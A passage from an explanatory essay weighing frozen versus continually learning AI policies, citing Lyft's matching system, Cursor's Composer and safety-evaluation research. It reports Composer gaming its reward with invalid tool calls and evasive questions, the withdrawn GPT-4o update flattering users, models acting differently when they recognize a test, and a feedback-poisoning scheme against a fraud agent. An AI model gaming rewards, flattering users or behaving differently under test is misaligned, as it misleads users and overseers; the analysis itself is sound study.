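Here r is the fare, d is the length of the trip, s′ is the driver's situation at the destination, and α sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose V is $225 in Oakland at 7 a.m., and a driver there gets a $45 trip to a place where V is $200. Ignoring the discount, the trip is worth $245, which is $20 more than expected. With α = 0.1, the estimate for Oakland rises to $227. The system uses the latest estimates when it next matches drivers and riders, a few seconds later.

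Lyft tested the new system by switching whole regions back and forth between it and the old one. It could not give the new system to half of its users, because both halves would share the same drivers. Under the new system, the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%, and rider cancellations fell by 3%. Using internal models, Lyft estimated the added revenue at more than $30 million a year.

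The old system did not consider drivers' future earnings, so the test measured the combined effect of looking ahead and learning in real time. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes a similar system that retrains its estimates offline every week. In Uber's switching tests, driver earnings rose by 0.52% and cancellations by riders fell by 2.2%, so looking ahead evidently helps even without real-time learning. The effect of real-time learning can't be isolated by subtracting one company's result from the other's, because their markets and tests differ.

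Azagirre and colleagues show that the estimates adapt. In Miami, they rose above the previous week's level around New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce, and returned to it a few days later. But Lyft did not test a version with estimates frozen a week earlier, so nobody knows how much of the $30 million depends on this adaptation. The Rusting Pendulum experiment included frozen copies, but only in a simulation.

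### The argument for freezing

A test provides evidence about the policy as it was when tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests by refusing to write malware. After release, some users object to its refusals, most for legitimate reasons. If CodeBot learns from user satisfaction, it will gradually refuse less often, even if nobody attacks it. After six months, the original test results no longer describe the assistant people are using.

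*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that this loss of certification is a bigger drawback than the computing time learning takes, because benchmark results, security reviews and outside approvals apply to one specific set of weights. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that an update can also make the safety equipment around a robot's policy less reliable. For example, an alarm tuned to the old policy's movements may miss dangerous movements by the new one.

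*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that successful adaptation is not evidence that the system is still safe. The developer therefore has to renew the safety evidence after each update, even if the policy gets better at its task. If a full evaluation takes two weeks and the policy changes every two hours, there will be 168 newer versions by the time the results arrive.

Freezing also makes it easier to reproduce a failure. If a robot injures someone, investigators can load its policy, feed it the recorded sensor data and see what it does. With a continual learner, they need the parameters from the moment of the accident, so the software has to save every version of the parameters or enough data to reconstruct them.

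Accountability requires someone to have approved the policy that acted. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), a study of credit decisions, explains that financial firms expect each model change to have a cause, a test, an approver and a way to reverse it. Continuous weight updates do not come with any of these by default.

Frozen parameters are not enough for accountability, though. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that when an outside provider silently updates a model, neither the organization using it nor its regulator can tell that the audit evidence is out of date.

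### A robot study with a fixed planner

Freezing one part of an agent can make changes in its behavior easier to trace. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* with a simulated two-armed robot that had to insert a peg into a hole. Four skill modules took turns controlling the robot and kept retraining, while the planner that switched between them stayed fixed. If the robot's behavior changed, engineers could look up which module versions were running and rule out a change in the planner.

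The researchers compared this robot with one whose planner also kept changing. The table shows the highest success rate that each reached in 20 rounds of training, from three random starting points:

| Planner | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 73.3% | 23.3% | 70.0% | 55.6% |
| Changing | 50.0% | 73.3% | 43.3% | 55.6% |

Freezing the planner did not measurably hurt performance, but the runs varied so much that three runs of each planner could easily miss a difference. The comparison was also less demanding than it sounds, because the fixed planner was a timer that gave each module control in turn. The changing planner learned to imitate the same timetable, so it had little chance to find a better one. Both robots kept retraining their skills, so the study didn't test how a fully frozen robot would compare with one that learns.

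Qin and colleagues also caution that a record of versions does not prove what caused a change, since chance or the robot's surroundings could also have caused it. To establish causes, they deliberately damaged modules and measured the effects.

### How long test results stay valid

Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen policy is no safer, because it either degrades as the world changes or needs people to intervene, and both carry risks. Their argument is somewhat persuasive, since tests cover only the inputs that someone tried.

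Suppose a warehouse robot completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, 30 of them on wet floors. By the rule used earlier for small releases, its failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. But the 30 wet runs alone show only that the rate on wet floors is below about 10%. If wet floors go from 1% of the robot's work to 20%, the same tests are compatible with an overall failure rate of about 2%, 20 times the original limit, even though the policy hasn't changed.

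A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, as Cursor's research lead for the coding model Composer 2 described in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

Still, drift invalidates less of the test evidence for a frozen policy than for one that keeps learning. The developer can test the same frozen policy on wet floors and combine the new results with the old ones. If the policy has also changed, the old results may not apply even on dry floors.

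### When feedback rewards the wrong thing

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 gives reason for caution about the third premise. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

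OpenAI completed the release on April 25. Late on April 27, it changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The case also shows the limits of testing each version before release. OpenAI trained and evaluated this model before deploying it. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model anyway. The user trial could not correct the mistake because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that had helped cause the mistake.

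Cursor found errors of this kind in its coding agent, Composer, which also trains on users' responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two. Cursor originally left failed tool calls out of the training data, so the model learned to avoid a penalty by making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor corrected both rewards.

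Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to work on real users, because people who need working code will notice when they don't get it. That seems right for broken code, but users may reward flattery. Feedback is therefore more trustworthy when it measures something the user cannot easily misjudge, such as whether a driver completed a ride.

Some agents get very little feedback. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which its makers can measure closely in a factory but not in a home. They limit their claim to agents whose feedback is available and trustworthy.

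### Forgetting, loss of plasticity and poisoned feedback

Even with good feedback, learning one thing can damage another. In catastrophic forgetting, new experience harms abilities that the agent acquired earlier. It happens because many situations share the same parameters. Suppose a robot sets its braking distance with this rule:

distance = b + w (if the floor is wet)

Training gives b = 0.5 meters and w = 0.6, so the robot brakes 1.1 meters away on a wet floor. The company then puts a coating with better grip on the indoor floors, and the robot learns there that 0.3 meters is enough. The loading dock has no coating and still gets wet. If the robot lowers b to 0.3, it will brake only 0.9 meters away on the wet dock, so its braking there gets worse even though it hasn't visited the dock.

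One remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with new ones during training. *Continual Learning of Dynamical Systems in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) tested it on a network that learned to reproduce four physical and mathematical systems, one after another. Replay helped the network remember the first two, but a measure of error on the third still rose from 2.67 to 10.11 with one form of replay and from 3.09 to 4.90 with another.

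A policy that keeps learning does not always forget. *ContinualDrive* (2026) updated a driving planner on several groups of traffic situations, one after another. In one simulation, the planner's driving score on earlier groups fell by 0.042 and 0.083 in two runs, but rose by 0.039 when the groups came in reverse order. Part of this difference arose because reversing the order changed which groups counted as earlier.

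Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, distinguish forgetting from two related problems. In one of these, loss of plasticity, changes from earlier learning gradually reduce the agent's ability to learn anything new. For example, part of a neural network may end up giving zero for every input. Small adjustments then have no effect on its output, so training gets no signal about which adjustment would help. Developers can reset such parts, but this may erase something useful.

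The stability gap is a sharp but temporary drop in performance on old tasks while the agent learns a new one. A test after training might miss it, but an agent that learns in deployment has to keep acting during the drop.

Behdin and colleagues treat forgetting and loss of plasticity as problems with particular learning methods and maintain that the agent still needs to adapt. Their view is a good reason to look for better methods, but a developer has to choose from existing ones. Meinert and colleagues list ten desirable properties for a continual learner, including keeping old skills while learning new ones and working within fixed limits on memory and computation. They know of no published evaluation that shows one agent with all ten.

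Poisoned feedback is data that someone has manipulated to change what the agent learns. The payment agent that recalculates its fraud rate every night is easy to poison. If fraudsters also make just over 760 honest purchases a day that carry a high signal, the fraud rate among high-signal payments falls from 12% to below the break-even point, and the agent starts to allow all of them. The fraudsters can then make as many fraudulent payments as they like until the next update. A frozen agent would keep blocking high-signal payments.

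The company could limit how far one night's data can change the policy or give less weight to new accounts. It could also check each update against records that outsiders cannot influence. Attackers can poison the training data of a frozen policy too, but the developer has more time to inspect it before release.

### Frequent tested replacement

A developer can get some of the benefits of learning by replacing a frozen policy often and testing each new version before release. Cursor does this with Composer. It collects users' responses, updates the weights and runs a set of automated tests on the new version, then releases it if there are no significant regressions. The process takes about five hours. In a live comparison for Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

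Behdin and colleagues object to relying on people to decide when to retrain, because people may not know when an update is needed.

Frequent releases give harmful versions more chances to get past the tests. Releasing a new version every five hours means about 1,750 releases a year. If 1% of candidates are harmful and the tests catch 95% of those, nearly one harmful version a year will get through. With four releases a year, one would get through about once in 500 years. But a five-hour update usually changes less than a three-month one, and the developer can replace a bad version sooner.

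Qin and colleagues measured how often such tests reject damaged and undamaged updates. Their software ran each new set of skill modules and the current set 30 times, and installed the new set only if its average reward was no more than 10% lower. This rule rejected all 12 versions that the researchers had deliberately damaged, although the damage was severe enough to make that likely. It also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged versions, some of which may have been improvements. Another rule installed every new version and restored the old one if reward fell by more than 15%. It caught nine of the 12 damaged versions after they had gone into use.

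A safety test can be badly misleading if it doesn't measure whether the robot still completes its tasks. On five of six tasks, one safety filter reduced violations of the safety limits by 98–100%, mostly by canceling the robot's actions. The robot completed none of the tasks with the filter on, but the original test did not measure success.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends building tests from past failures and making them stricter for agents with powerful tools than for assistants that can only read. Stricter tests also delay useful updates.

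### Learning within fixed limits

Another option is to let the policy learn but restrict how far its parameters can move. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) describes a method that calculates a region of parameter values in which a chosen safety property provably holds. If an update would take the parameters outside the region, the method moves them back inside. When there are several tasks to protect, the parameters must stay where all the regions overlap, so the room for learning can shrink with each new task. In the extreme case, the region contains only the original parameters, which preserves the safety property but rules out any learning.

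CABA, the certification method described earlier, has a related problem, because it can block changes that the developer wants. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) deals with this by having the developer declare which subjects an update should affect, then measuring drift only outside them. The study gave two language models four updates in a row, on medicine, law, company policy and corrected facts:

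| Drift outside the declared subjects | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updates | 19.0% | 41.1% |
| Restricted updates | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| Guaranteed limit for restricted updates | 12.0% | 17.6% |

The restrictions made the updates somewhat less effective. Correcting facts improved Qwen's results by 32.4 points instead of 44.8, and Llama's by 51.7 instead of 60.2. The guarantee also depends on the developer declaring the right subjects, which is harder when the agent learns from whatever its users do.

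### Learning only in memory

An agent can also keep its weights frozen and learn through notes or instructions, which helped considerably in the banking tests described earlier. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* recommends this approach for credit decisions. An edit to the instructions changes a named piece of text, so a person can see, test, approve and reverse it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly argues that a developer can delete harmful information from a document but cannot reliably remove it from a model's weights.

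The edits still need tests, as the faulty changes to Claude Code showed. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends testing the whole system, including its memory, tools and workflow.

This kind of learning can't go far beyond what the model can already do. In the credit system, engineers have to step in if the model can't do a task, however good its instructions are.

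### Which facts favor each option

The choice depends mainly on how fast the world changes, how soon reliable feedback arrives and how much harm one bad update could do.

| Option | Facts that favor it |
|---|---|
| Freeze until a planned replacement | Drift is slow, mistakes are severe or permanent, or feedback is late or unreliable |
| Replace often, with tests | Feedback arrives within hours, automated tests catch most harmful changes, and the old version is easy to restore |
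| Learn within fixed limits | The developer knows in advance what may change and can measure everything that should not |
| Learn only in memory | The model has the necessary skills but lacks current facts or local rules |
| Learn after every decision | Conditions change faster than anyone can test a new version, mistakes are small, and outsiders cannot easily manipulate the feedback |

Lyft's matching system fits the last row fairly well. Demand can change within an hour, and a poor match usually means a longer wait.

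In the earlier replacement example, the company's best schedule cost 400 a day. For a rough comparison, suppose a continual learner would avoid this cost entirely but need 100 a day of extra monitoring, and each harmful update would cost 50,000. Learning is then cheaper only if harmful updates happen less often than once every 167 days. If drift is four times as fast, the best schedule costs 800 a day, and learning is cheaper even with a harmful update every 72 days.

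The company may not know how often harmful updates will happen. To be 95% confident that they happen less than once every 167 days on average, it would have to run the learner for about 500 days without one, assuming the risk stays constant. It could gather this evidence more cheaply by letting the learner handle only 1% of decisions at first, since a harmful update would then cost about 500 instead of 50,000.
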